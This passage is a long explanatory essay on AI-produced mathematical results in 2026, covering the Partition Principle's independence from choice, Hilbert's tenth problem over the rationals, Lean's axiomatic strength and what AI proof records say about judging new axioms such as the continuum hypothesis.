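The axiom of choice clearly implies the Partition Principle, and the hard question was whether the converse holds. *Axiom of choice and the partition principle* (Venkataramani, 2021) credits Bertrand Russell with introducing the principle. According to Karagila's *On the Partition Principle*, Cesare Burali-Forti came close to it slightly earlier, in the late nineteenth century, when he wrote that a collection of sets is never larger than their union. Russell noticed that this is false if the sets can overlap.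 For example, the union of the three sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} has only two members.

Felix Bernstein used the Partition Principle in a proof in 1901, and Beppo Levi stated it explicitly the next year to show what was wrong with that proof. Ernst Zermelo proposed the axiom of choice partly because it implies the principle. Russell claimed that the two are equivalent, but he never gave a proof. *Iterating PP-packages without Choice* (Gilson, 2026) dates the claim to 1906. Karagila, a set theorist who specialises in the axiom of choice, called the question of their equivalence the oldest open problem in set theory.

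### How much choice the principle provides

Russell's claim was reasonable, because the Partition Principle does imply a good deal of choice. David Pincus proved in 1978 that it lets us choose one member from each set in any family of nonempty sets that can be well-ordered, meaning arranged in a sequence, possibly very long, in which every nonempty part has a first member.

For an ordinary infinite sequence of sets X₀, X₁, X₂, …, the argument starts with lists of choices from the first n sets. These exist for every n because choosing from finitely many sets needs no choice axiom. We give the lists labels from a well-ordered set that grows with n. It grows so quickly that there are too many labels for lists of length n to match one to one with the labelled lists shorter than n.

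Sending each labelled list to its label gives a function that reaches every label. By the Partition Principle, we can then send different labels to different labelled lists. There are too many labels for all of them to go to short lists, so for any length, some label must go to a list at least that long. To choose from X₅, we find the first label that goes to a list long enough to include a choice from X₅, and use that choice. The same rule works for every other set in the sequence.

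The argument does not work for families that we can't put in a well-ordered sequence, since there would be no "first label" to find. So refuting Russell requires a model of ZF in which choice fails only for families of this kind.

### How symmetry makes choice fail

Cohen's method for building models without the axiom of choice relies on indistinguishable objects. Suppose that swapping two objects a and b makes no difference to anything else. The swap doesn't change the pair {a, b}, but it turns a rule that chooses a into a rule that chooses b. If we keep only what the swap leaves unchanged, we keep the pair but lose every rule for choosing one of its members. *Choice principles in countable partition models* (2026) has a three-sentence proof of this kind about "atoms", objects that are not sets.

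ZF has no atoms, so Cohen used forcing to create sets that could play the same role:

1. Start with a model of ZFC and add infinitely many new sets of whole numbers, a₀, a₁, a₂, and so on. Whatever is true in the enlarged model follows from some finite piece of information about the new sets, such as "5 belongs to a₂ and 7 does not", together with facts about the original model.
2. Every set in the enlarged model has a name in the original one. A name is like a recipe, and it refers to the new sets by their index numbers. Permuting the index numbers may change the recipe.
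3. Keep a set only if it has a recipe that depends on finitely many index numbers, in the sense that permuting all the others leaves the recipe unchanged. Require the same of its members, their members, and so on. The sets that remain form a model of ZF.

The set A of all the new sets remains in the model, because a permutation only rearranges the members of A. But the model contains no infinite list of different members of A.

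Suppose it did contain such a list. The recipe for the list would depend on finitely many index numbers, say 0 to 9. Since the list is infinite, it has entries other than a₀ to a₉, and some finite piece of information guarantees, for instance, that the twentieth entry is a₁₇. This information involves only finitely many of the new sets, so some set is left out, say a₅₀. Swapping 17 and 50 leaves the recipe unchanged, but the swapped information guarantees that the twentieth entry is a₅₀. The two pieces of information are compatible, so both could be true, and the list would then have two different twentieth entries, which is impossible.

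### Why the familiar models don't refute Russell

Choice fails in Cohen's model, but so does the Partition Principle. The finite lists of different members of the infinite set A include lists of every length, so mapping each list to its length reaches every whole number. The Partition Principle would then let us assign a different list to each whole number. Finitely many members of A can form only finitely many such lists, so joining the assigned lists in order and deleting repeats would give an infinite list of different members of A, which the model does not contain.

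The Partition Principle also fails in models where every set of real numbers has a well-defined length, such as the one in which the colouring problem in the previous section needed so many colours. Wacław Sierpiński's 1918 work shows that the principle implies that some set of reals has no such length. In these models, grouping together real numbers that differ by a rational number produces more groups than there are real numbers, so a line can be divided into more parts than it has points.

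A natural remedy is to let the recipes depend on more of the index numbers, which preserves more choice. By 1969, Azriel Levy and Pincus had shown that choice can hold for every well-ordered family and still fail in general. This avoids the conflict with Pincus's later theorem, but it doesn't establish the Partition Principle. For the principle to hold, every function in the model that reaches its whole target needs a one-to-one function going the other way that is symmetric enough to be in the model too. One could try adding the missing functions by more forcing, but this creates new sets, which may need further functions, and it may also restore the axiom of choice.

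Several attempts came before OpenAI's. One used an unconventional theory called Flow, in which functions act on themselves, but Karagila reported that the researchers had started over. In January 2026 Gilson announced a proof that starts from a symmetric model of Cohen's type, and posted five versions in under three weeks. Specialists evidently did not consider the problem solved, since Karagila was still offering a bottle of whisky for a solution in October.

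### OpenAI's proof and Karagila's objection

OpenAI's model proved that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Its preprint cites one of Karagila's papers as an introduction to symmetric extensions, the general name for models like Cohen's. We specify such a model by choosing which sets the forcing adds, which permutations to allow, and how much symmetry to demand. We can also repeat the construction, with different choices at each stage. The proof must make some of these choices differently from Cohen, since his make it impossible to pick one element from each set even in a simple infinite sequence of sets.

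The preprint comes with Lean code. Lean's three standard axioms include a version of the axiom of choice, but the proof can use choice freely, as Cohen did, because the theorem is that choice can't be proved from ZF and the Partition Principle, not that choice is false. To state this, the code has to define the formulas of set theory, the axioms of ZF and what counts as a proof or a model. As with all of OpenAI's Lean files, somebody has to compare the code's final statement with the paper's. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* describes a paper on a 1960 conjecture in algebra whose code proves only Corollary 5.4.

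Karagila (2026), in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, responds angrily to the preprint, which he calls unclear and muddled. He found the terminology slightly wrong, some lemmas out of place, and at least three sets of unpublished lecture notes among the references. After more than 15 years of work on the axiom of choice, he can usually skim a paper on the subject and see what its authors are trying to do, but he couldn't with this one. He says a journal should reject it without review, and compares the whole release to a denial-of-service attack because experts would have to drop their own work to decipher it.

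He had only looked briefly at the preprint, had not looked at the Lean code, which he describes as enormous, and did not plan to work through the proof. So he is criticising the writing and doesn't identify any mistake in the mathematics. I think the criticism is fair as far as it goes, and it resembles Moshkovitz's complaint about the Unique Games paper. It is especially serious for this theorem because set theorists want to know how to build similar models, not just that one exists, and a Lean file that nobody can follow doesn't help much with that.

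OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the point. Later in October, it announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers

The release's best-known result about computation concerns the rational version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof that no algorithm can solve the integer version turns computer programs into equations.

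A set of integers is called Diophantine if there is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients that has an integer solution exactly when the parameter t is in the set. The even integers are Diophantine because t − 2x = 0 has an integer solution x exactly when t is even. The nonnegative integers are too, because t = w² + x² + y² + z² has an integer solution exactly when t is at least 0, since every nonnegative integer is a sum of four squares.

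In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved that equations can define every set that a program can list, if the unknowns may also appear as exponents. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that unknown exponents are not needed. A program can list all the programs that stop, by running more and more of them for longer and longer. So there is a single polynomial P such that P(t, x₁, ..., xₙ) = 0 has an integer solution if and only if program number t stops. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has an integer solution. Such an algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (2026) proves that no such algorithm exists even for equations with ten unknowns, fewer than in earlier proofs.

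### From integers to fractions

This does not settle what happens if fractions are also allowed as solutions. That is a different question, because an equation like 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in integers. Allowing even more numbers can make the problem easier. If the unknowns can be any real numbers, Tarski's algorithm always gives the right answer.

The usual plan for the rational numbers (ℚ) was to find an equation that picks out the integers (ℤ) among them, called a Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ. It would be a polynomial f such that a rational number t is an integer if and only if f(t, x₁, ..., xₙ) = 0 has a rational solution. We could then check whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 114, for example, has an integer solution by looking for a rational solution in which x, y and z each meet the condition given by f. These equations can be combined into one by writing each as a polynomial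 equal to zero, then setting the sum of the squares of the polynomials to zero. An algorithm that decides whether any polynomial equation has a rational solution would therefore also decide whether any has an integer solution, which is impossible.

Robinson found a definition of the integers in 1949, but its logical form was too complicated for this purpose. In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann found a polynomial that picks out the rational numbers that are not integers. This was close, but the plan needs a polynomial with which an example can confirm that a number is an integer, and Koenigsmann's only lets an example confirm that it is not.

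### How the new proof works

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's proof is 62 pages long and avoids defining the integers. In *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) explain the main ideas while working out a simpler version.

The proof uses points on the elliptic curve y² = x³ − (3 − √2)²x whose coordinates have the form a + b√2, where a and b are rational. A fixed formula adds any two of these points. Adding each point to itself gives exactly the multiples nP of a single point P, with one multiple for each integer n. The coordinates of nP, written as a few rational numbers, can therefore represent n, and adding these multiples corresponds to adding integers.

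Multiplication is harder, and the proof handles it by comparing remainders. For suitable primes and suitable points nP and mP, a ratio calculated from the coordinates leaves the same remainder as n/m when divided by the prime. One matching remainder isn't enough to show that two numbers are equal, but many together can be. For example, if two whole numbers below 1,000 have the same remainders when divided by 7, 11 and 13, their difference is a multiple of 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, so the numbers must be equal.

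To use this idea, we need to express "5 divides x" by equations in rational numbers. This is awkward because x/5 is rational whether or not 5 divides x. The solution is a property Φ that equations in rational numbers can express. Every integer has Φ, but no number has it if some odd prime divides the denominator an odd number of times. For instance, 1/3 and 1/27 don't have it. We can then test whether 5 divides an integer x by checking whether x²/5 has Φ. If 5 divides x, then x²/5 is an integer, so it has Φ. If 5 doesn't divide x, then x²/5 has denominator 5, so it doesn't have Φ.

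This leaves three jobs, for each of which Kozachinskiy and colleagues assume a well-known conjecture. OpenAI's proof assumes none of the three:

| What the proof has to do | Conjecture in the simpler version | What OpenAI used instead |
|---|---|---|
| show that every integer has property Φ, by finding rational solutions to certain equations | finiteness of part of a group that measures how badly local tests for solutions can fail | a new theorem on the rational points of elliptic curves |
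| limit how large the numbers can be compared with the primes that divide them | the *abc* conjecture | an exponentially weaker bound, based on a new theorem about the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture |
| find enough suitable primes | Dickson's conjecture, that linear formulas are prime together infinitely often unless there is an obvious obstacle | a version of the Green–Tao theorem on patterns in the primes |

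The new theorems on elliptic curves and on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture come from two companion preprints in the same release, so the result depends on three OpenAI papers. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, quotes OpenAI's remark that its construction gives "no single existential definition" of the integers. The construction translates problems about integers into problems about rational numbers, but it doesn't supply one test that works for every rational number.

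Thanases Pheidas had already proposed the overall strategy in a paper published in 2000. He expected that combining an elliptic curve, divisibility conditions and a property like Φ would solve the problem, but he lacked a way to do the three jobs in the table. OpenAI's preprint doesn't cite his paper.

### What has happened since October

The answer no longer depends on OpenAI's three papers. On 5 November, two AI-generated preprints gave Diophantine definitions of the integers in the rationals, so the usual plan works after all. Farhangi's preprint assumes OpenAI's results, but Elliot Glazer's is self-contained. Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, followed with an AI-assisted version that is much easier to read.

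On 19 November, Pasten and Vidaux wrote in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (2026) that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's original proof, and that several researchers were still checking Glazer's. But they consider it safe to assume that Burungale's proof is complete, and they already build on it. *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026) is about how few unknowns a diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ needs.

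An AI system found an approach that worked, and within weeks people using AI had turned it into a stronger theorem with a proof that specialists will vouch for. This is a much better outcome than the Partition Principle has had so far. One reason may be that many number theorists already knew Pheidas's plan and could recognise its parts.

The stronger theorem also refutes some conjectures. Barry Mazur conjectured that the rational points of a shape defined by polynomials, together with all the points they come arbitrarily close to, form finitely many connected pieces. The integers form infinitely many separate pieces, so a Diophantine definition of them produces a shape that violates the conjecture. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that a conjecture of Pasten's also fails.

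The theorem about algorithms also limits what can be proved. If ZFC proves only true statements about whole numbers, then by the same argument as for the halting problem, there are infinitely many equations that have no solution in fractions but for which ZFC can't prove this. Nobody had previously been able to show that independence occurs in this part of number theory.

### Unique solutions and fluid computers

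Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists two related results from the release. One is about "single-fold" representations. In Matiyasevich's theorem, the equation for a program that stops may have many solutions, even infinitely many, but in a single-fold representation it has exactly one. The other result is that Hilbert's tenth problem remains undecidable even if every equation is guaranteed to have at most one integer solution. It follows that no algorithm can compute a bound on the size of that solution, because we could then decide the problem by searching all the numbers up to the bound.

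The other result is that a flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, with a suitable outside force, can carry out any computation that a computer can. One could therefore set up a flow that reaches some recognisable state if and only if a given program stops. No algorithm can predict for every such flow whether it will reach that state, even from an exact description of the starting conditions and the force. This theorem is about the equations rather than real water, and it is separate from the question of whether a flow can break down.

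### Shelah's categoricity conjecture

The choice of axioms could matter a great deal for another result in the release, on a conjecture of Saharon Shelah's. The conjecture is about how many different structures of a given kind and size there can be. For example, two vector spaces over the rational numbers, where vectors can be added and multiplied by fractions, are essentially the same if they have the same dimension. There are many countable ones, since the dimension can be 1, 2, 3, and so on. But in an uncountable space the dimension equals the number of vectors, so there is only one space of each uncountable size.

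Shelah conjectured that this pattern holds for a wide range of kinds of structure: if there is exactly one structure of some sufficiently large size, there is exactly one of every sufficiently large size. The arguments that forcing can't affect the Riemann hypothesis or the breakdown of fluids don't apply to this conjecture, because it is about infinite sets of all sizes.

Shelah and Sebastien Vasey had already proved the conjecture assuming that there are arbitrarily large strongly compact cardinals. This is a large cardinal axiom, which ZFC cannot prove if ZFC is consistent. It is not clear from the title of OpenAI's result, "Shelah's eventual categoricity and the prescribed-threshold obstruction", whether the proof makes any such assumption. If it uses ZFC alone, the model has shown that a theorem that seemed to need new axioms can be proved without them. If it also assumes large cardinals,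 the conclusion is only as secure as that assumption, which the proof gives no reason to believe.

### What an independence proof leaves unanswered

Like Cohen's theorem about the continuum hypothesis, the theorem about the Partition Principle assumes that the axioms are consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary theorem that a computer can check. Unsurprisingly, a system that can prove hard theorems can also prove some of this kind.

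A proof that a statement is independent of certain axioms shows that neither the statement nor its negation follows from them. It doesn't show whether the statement is true. OpenAI's model has proved that one can accept the Partition Principle and reject the axiom of choice without contradiction, but this gives no reason to accept or reject the axiom.

Most mathematicians accepted the axiom of choice long ago, so it is easy to overlook that proving it independent of the other axioms doesn't settle whether it is true. This is much harder to ignore for the continuum hypothesis. If an AI system had discovered forcing in 1963 instead of Cohen, it would have proved a great theorem, but Gödel would still have wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

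Hilbert's tenth problem is different because Hilbert asked for a method. A proof that no such method exists fully answers his request, and no new axiom could change that.

Pluralists would say that nothing about the continuum hypothesis remains unanswered either, since they think there is no further fact to discover. If they are right, AI systems can already answer questions of this sort as fully as possible, and the Partition Principle is an example.

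This is much harder to believe about equations. If an equation has no solution in fractions but ZFC can't prove it, few people would conclude that there is no fact of the matter, because any solution could be written down and checked. A proof of independence cannot settle whether pluralists are right about sets, because their opponents accept the same proof.

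## What the solved and unsolved problems are evidence for

Some people think the continuum hypothesis (CH) is either true or false, whatever the axioms imply. AI's successes on open problems do not show whether it could find out which. The axioms settle every conjecture that AI has proved or refuted, and that would be so whether AI was good or hopeless at questions like CH. The same would apply if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

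### Selection by the proof checker

If a statement is independent of Lean's axioms, neither it nor its negation has a Lean proof. So however many theorems AI systems prove in Lean, none of them can be such a statement. Much the same limit applies to proofs in ordinary language, since a referee would send back a paper that relied on an axiom nobody had accepted.

Adamczewski and Bloom mention in a footnote to their test on 68 of Erdős's conjectures that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms. No system could then complete the task. Arguing for a new axiom wouldn't help, because their checker rejects any submission that declares an axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A submission with a well-justified new axiom would get the same score as one that assumes the conjecture.

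### How strong Lean's axioms are

Lean's axioms go somewhat beyond ZFC. Lean sorts mathematical objects into a sequence of universes, each larger than the last. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed how to translate Lean into set theory. His translation turns each large universe into the collection of all sets below some inaccessible cardinal. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that we can't reach from smaller sizes, either by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The sets below it form a model of ZFC, so ZFC can't prove that inaccessible cardinals exist unless ZFC is inconsistent.

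A single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes. The matching set theory is therefore ZFC plus, for each whole number n, an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro proved that Lean and this theory are equiconsistent. This means that if either is consistent, so is the other, as Carneiro explains in an online chat (Huỳnh and Carneiro, 2021).

This doesn't guarantee that the two systems prove the same theorems. ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but a proof from that axiom would persuade nobody. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and the matching set theory do have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So if a proof of the twin prime conjecture passed Lean's checks, anyone who believes in ZFC and inaccessible cardinals should accept the conjecture.

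Lean can therefore settle some statements that ZFC leaves open. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that even a small part of Lean, with none of the three standard axioms and only the added assumption that every statement is either true or false, can prove that ZF is consistent. So Lean can prove that the 215-state Turing machine from the busy beaver problem never stops, which ZFC can't prove if it is consistent. An AI system that wrote out this proof would have settled a question independent of ZFC, but it would deserve no credit for the axioms, which Lean's designers had already chosen.

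It can be hard to tell whether a particular Lean proof needs the extra strength. Kevin Buzzard, who was formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, says in a chat (Buzzard and Rute 2025) that Carneiro has thought about processing Lean proofs to show that they don't need inaccessible cardinals. Apparently this is difficult in practice because universes are everywhere in Lean.

### What a Lean proof of CH would mean

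The theorem of Bresolin and Mamino doesn't cover CH, which is about arbitrary sets of real numbers. But Carneiro and Paz (2024) discuss the question in another chat, and Carneiro says there that CH is independent in Lean as well. The reason is that inaccessible cardinals survive the constructions of Gödel and Cohen:

1. Suppose Lean accepted a valid proof of CH. Carneiro's translation turns Lean's real numbers, and all sets of them, into the ordinary ones. So there would be a proof of CH from ZFC and the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, for some n.
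2. If those axioms are consistent, they have a model. Apply Cohen's forcing to it, adding enough real numbers to make CH false. The number of new reals is tiny compared with an inaccessible cardinal, and the inaccessible cardinals remain inaccessible.
3. The enlarged model satisfies all the axioms in step 1, but CH is false in it. This is impossible if the axioms prove CH, so the axioms must be inconsistent. By Carneiro's theorem Lean would be inconsistent too, and it would be possible to prove 0 = 1 in it.

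A valid proof that CH is false would have the same consequence. In that case we use Gödel's inner model, where CH is true and the inaccessible cardinals are still inaccessible.

If an AI system produced a Lean proof of CH, mathematicians would first check that it stated CH correctly, and then look for a bug in the checker. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a bug in the kernel of Lean 3 that let through a false proof. The current version has a worse record, and de Moura links to two post-mortems on its kernel from August 2026 alone. The consistency proof for the checker con-leche rules out mistakes in its own code but not in its compiler. The related checker con-ron is a translation into another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. A proof of CH that passed both checkers would be alarming, but it wouldn't be a reason to believe CH, since an inconsistent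 system also proves that CH is false.

### A Bayesian example

AI's proofs could still be indirect evidence that AI can settle questions like CH. Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how strong this evidence is.

Let J be the hypothesis that a certain AI system is good at judging which new axioms to accept, and let R be its record of certified proofs. Then

odds of J after seeing R = odds of J before × P(R if J is true) / P(R if J is false).

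Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance, that the system is a good judge. If a good judge and a bad judge are equally likely to produce the record, R, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 20 per cent. This is true however astonishing the record is. Even if R had a probability of one in a million either way, the two probabilities would cancel.

The case for equal probabilities is that none of the problems in the record required the system to judge an axiom. The axioms were set before it started, and the checker would have rejected a proof that used any others.

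The strongest reply is that the two abilities may share a cause. To find a long proof, a system has to guess which unproved statements are plausible and worth pursuing, as Claude did when it suggested a chain of theta lifts for the Riemann hypothesis. Judging an axiom also means deciding whether an unproved statement is plausible and what would follow from it. If general mathematical ability produces both, systems that are good at proving theorems are more likely than others to be good at judging axioms.

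To see how much this matters, imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are good judges of axioms and 100 have a record like the one from 2026. If the two abilities are unrelated, 20 of the 100 provers are good judges. Now suppose the correlation between them is 0.3, which most people would call modest. If a is the share of good judges, b the share of provers and r the correlation, then the share of systems that are both is

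ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)) = 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.056.

So 56 of the 100 provers are good judges, and the chance has risen from 20 to 56 per cent. The increase is smaller if a record like this is common:

| Correlation | Chance of good judgement if 1 system in 10 has such a record | If 1 in 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 32% |

A modest correlation could therefore make the record quite strong evidence, especially for people who thought a few years ago that such a record was very unlikely. So a weak correlation isn't a reason to dismiss the reply. The reply does depend on the correlation existing at all, which nobody has been able to measure because there is no agreed list of correct answers about axioms to score a system against.

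Success at proving theorems is probably weaker evidence of good judgment about axioms in AI than in people. AlphaProof, for example, learned from whether Lean accepted its attempted proofs, so its training corrected bad guesses about what was provable. No such check exists for guesses about axioms. If this kind of training is enough to explain a system's proofs, we have less reason to attribute them to a general ability that would also help with axioms.

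Even among people, great skill at proving theorems doesn't lead to agreement about the continuum hypothesis (CH). Cantor thought CH was true, while Cohen predicted that people might come to see it as obviously false (Aaronson 2003, *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*). One of them was wrong, unless there is no fact about whether CH is true.

### How often the model failed

Any independent problems would be among those that AI failed to solve, so the failures might seem more promising as evidence. For a long time, though, the companies said little about them. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", and they quote Tao's remark that companies announce successes but not failures.

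OpenAI did say how many problems it gave its model for its October release, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 722 papers fall into 372 groups, one for each problem, so the model had some success on about 9 per cent of the problems. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63 per cent of the 372 and a solution in special cases for another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems attempted.

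Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45 per cent success rate from an earlier announcement. The difference is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the problems when it announced the October results, and a harder selection would lower the rate even if the model had improved. The effort per problem also matters. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents.

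The selection is much clearer in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Bloom chose only those of the 652 open problems on his website whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He set no upper limit on difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, for a score of 3 per cent.

The researchers made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five. All the attempts together, including the original test, cost over $220,000. One of the new solutions was a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says that a graph with enough links contains every tree of a given size. The model proved it in one of three attempts. Someone who stopped after two failures might have concluded that the model could not prove it. The model made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in all, without solving any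 of them.

### Independent or only hard

These failures hardly change the odds that a problem is independent of the axioms. An attempt to prove or refute an independent statement always fails, but OpenAI's model also failed to solve about 94 per cent of its problems, nearly all of which the axioms presumably settle. A failure therefore multiplies the odds of independence by about 1/0.94, or 1.06. If one open problem in 1,000 is independent, a failure raises the chance to about 1 in 940.

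A model can also fail in other ways. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that it might find a correct argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard theorems that Lean's library doesn't yet include. Some other tests ask for an example, such as a graph with certain properties, and the task is impossible if no example exists. The organisers of one such test estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. These problems need not be independent, since there may well be a proof from the axioms that no example exists.

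No general method can tell which statements are independent of ZFC and which are just hard to settle. Suppose a program could always tell whether ZFC settles a given statement, and suppose ZFC proves only true statements about whole numbers. To find out whether a program p stops, we would first use this program to check whether ZFC settles the statement "p stops". If it does, we search through proofs until we find one that proves or refutes the statement. If it doesn't, then p never stops, because ZFC can prove that a program stops whenever it does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For the same reason, nobody can calculate for every statement how long to search for a proof before giving up.

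Goodstein's theorem illustrates how this would look from the outside. Take a whole number and write it in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 4 = 2², we get 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60. The numbers grow for an enormous number of steps, but by the theorem, every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

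Peano arithmetic can't prove this theorem, although ZFC can. An AI system restricted to Peano arithmetic would never prove it, and its repeated failures would look much like failures on a difficult theorem that does have a proof in Peano arithmetic.

So it takes a proof to show that a statement is independent. *independence day* (2013), a post on a computational complexity blog, points out that the claim of independence is more complicated than the original statement. Someone who turns to independence because the original problem was too hard may therefore be taking on a harder one.

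### Past suggestions that famous problems were independent

People have nevertheless long suspected independence, especially for P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson's survey describes how opinion moved back and forth. In the 1970s, researchers attacked the problem with ideas from logic, and some explicitly raised the possibility that it would prove independent, as CH had. In the 1980s, they made progress by analysing simple kinds of circuit, and independence came to seem no more likely for P versus NP than for any other natural problem. Pessimism returned in the 1990s, when Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that the circuit methods had a basic limitation. Razborov also proved, under assumptions from cryptography, that certain weak systems of arithmetic can't settle a version of the question.

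Aaronson concluded that P ≠ NP is either true or false, but that we might be unable to prove which, and unable to prove that no such proof exists. In a later post, *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, he says the problem could be independent of systems like ZF, but calls this "rather unlikely".

The survey also explains why a proof of independence would be so surprising. Apart from Gödel's own method, the known ways of showing a statement independent of Peano arithmetic prove something stronger. The statement stays independent even if we add, as new axioms, all true statements that are refutable by example. Two groups of researchers noticed in the late 1980s and early 1990s what this implies for P versus NP:

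1. Consider the claim that, for every input length n above some fixed number, no circuit with at most n^(log n) gates solves a standard hard problem called SAT. A single circuit that worked at a single length would refute this claim, and we can check any given circuit at any given length by a finite calculation.
2. The claim implies P ≠ NP. A fast program for SAT would give circuits whose size is a fixed power of n, and any such power eventually falls below n^(log n).
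3. If the claim is true, it is among the added axioms, and P ≠ NP follows from them. So if one of the known methods showed P ≠ NP to be independent, the claim would have to be false, wherever we set the minimum length.

There would then be circuits of size n^(log n) that solve SAT for infinitely many input lengths. That size is only slightly larger than polynomial, and a refinement of the argument brings it even closer to polynomial. A proof by these methods that P ≠ NP is independent would therefore show that P ≠ NP is almost false.

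Aaronson mentions the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture as typical natural problems, the sort that optimists about P versus NP used for comparison. If the Riemann hypothesis were independent of ZFC, it would be true, so anyone who suspected it was independent should also have believed it. Aaronson notes that the hero of the novel *Uncle Petros and Goldbach's Conjecture* misses this point when he wonders whether Goldbach's conjecture is independent.

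Adamczewski and Bloom similarly suggest that the number of colours needed to colour the plane, so that points at distance 1 get different colours, might be independent of ZFC. This is possible, but it would be very different from the independence of CH. If a given number of colours were too few, ZFC could prove it using a finite set of points. So if ZFC can't settle whether that number is enough, then it is enough.

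### How much long resistance reveals

The results of 2026 suggest that problems the axioms settle often stay open for a century. That would weaken the argument that if the best mathematicians have failed for that long, perhaps there is no proof to find.

Cantor proposed CH in 1878, and its independence proof was complete 85 years later. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years, almost twice as long, and was then proved. Erdős posed another long-open problem in 1931, which he called perhaps his first serious one. Different subsets of the numbers 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(n−1) always have different sums. Erdős conjectured that any n positive whole numbers with this property must include one that is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this after 95 years, in an attempt that took 27 hours and cost $405.

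The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are relevant to the pessimism about P versus NP. Like P ≠ NP, VP ≠ VNP is a claim that no fast method exists, and it went unproved for decades. Its proof doesn't settle P ≠ NP, and the obstacles that Razborov and Rudich found concern a different kind of circuit. But the lack of progress on such claims now looks more like a shortage of ideas than a sign that the axioms are too weak.

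AI's successes don't show that independence is rare among famous problems. If some open problems in number theory are independent, AI couldn't have proved or refuted them, so its record would look the same whether or not such problems exist.

As AI solves more problems, though, a problem's remaining unsolved may become a better sign that it is independent. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, of which 5 are independent, and AI systems prove or refute 900 of the other 995. Independent problems then make up 5 per cent of those still open, up from 0.5 per cent. If these are problems in arithmetic, forcing can't show which five are independent, so somebody would have to find an argument closer to Gödel's.

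## How mathematicians argue about questions the axioms leave open

Set theorists have known since the 1960s that ZFC leaves many of their questions open, and some have tried to answer those questions anyway. Many of them now agree on the answers to one family of questions about definable sets of real numbers. They disagree about the continuum hypothesis (CH), and some doubt that it has an answer.

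### Gödel's two grounds for a new axiom

Gödel discussed how to justify a new axiom in an essay on CH that he published in 1947 and expanded in 1964. One justification is that the axiom follows from what we mean by a set. On the usual picture, sets form in stages, and each stage contains all the sets whose members appeared earlier. Stopping at the stages that ZFC can reach seems arbitrary, so there should be a stage beyond them, which is roughly the argument for inaccessible cardinals. Gödel wrote that axioms of this kind "only unfold the content of the concept of set".

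The other ground for accepting an axiom is its success. An axiom might solve so many problems and simplify so many proofs that mathematicians would have to accept it, much as physicists accept a well-established theory. Gödel especially valued consequences that mathematicians can check without the axiom, such as a theorem that is easy to prove with it but hard to prove without it. Set theorists now call the first kind of reason intrinsic and the second extrinsic.

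Gödel suspected that CH was false because he found some of its consequences implausible. For example, CH implies that a line contains an uncountable set of points so thin that, for any sequence of lengths, intervals of those lengths can cover it. The set theorist Donald Martin later replied that some people couldn't see why Gödel's examples were implausible.

In *Large Cardinals and Determinacy*, Koellner (2011) sets aside self-evidence as a basis for choosing axioms because people disagree about what is self-evident. The statements every mathematician would accept as self-evident might amount to little more than a system much weaker than Peano arithmetic.

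Koellner divides the search for axioms into the problem of finding out which systems are consistent and the problem of choosing between systems of equal strength. Large cardinal axioms raise the first problem, because adding one to ZFC gives a stronger system that can prove ZFC consistent. CH raises only the second, because adding CH or its negation to ZFC doesn't make the system stronger in this sense.

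### Games that never end

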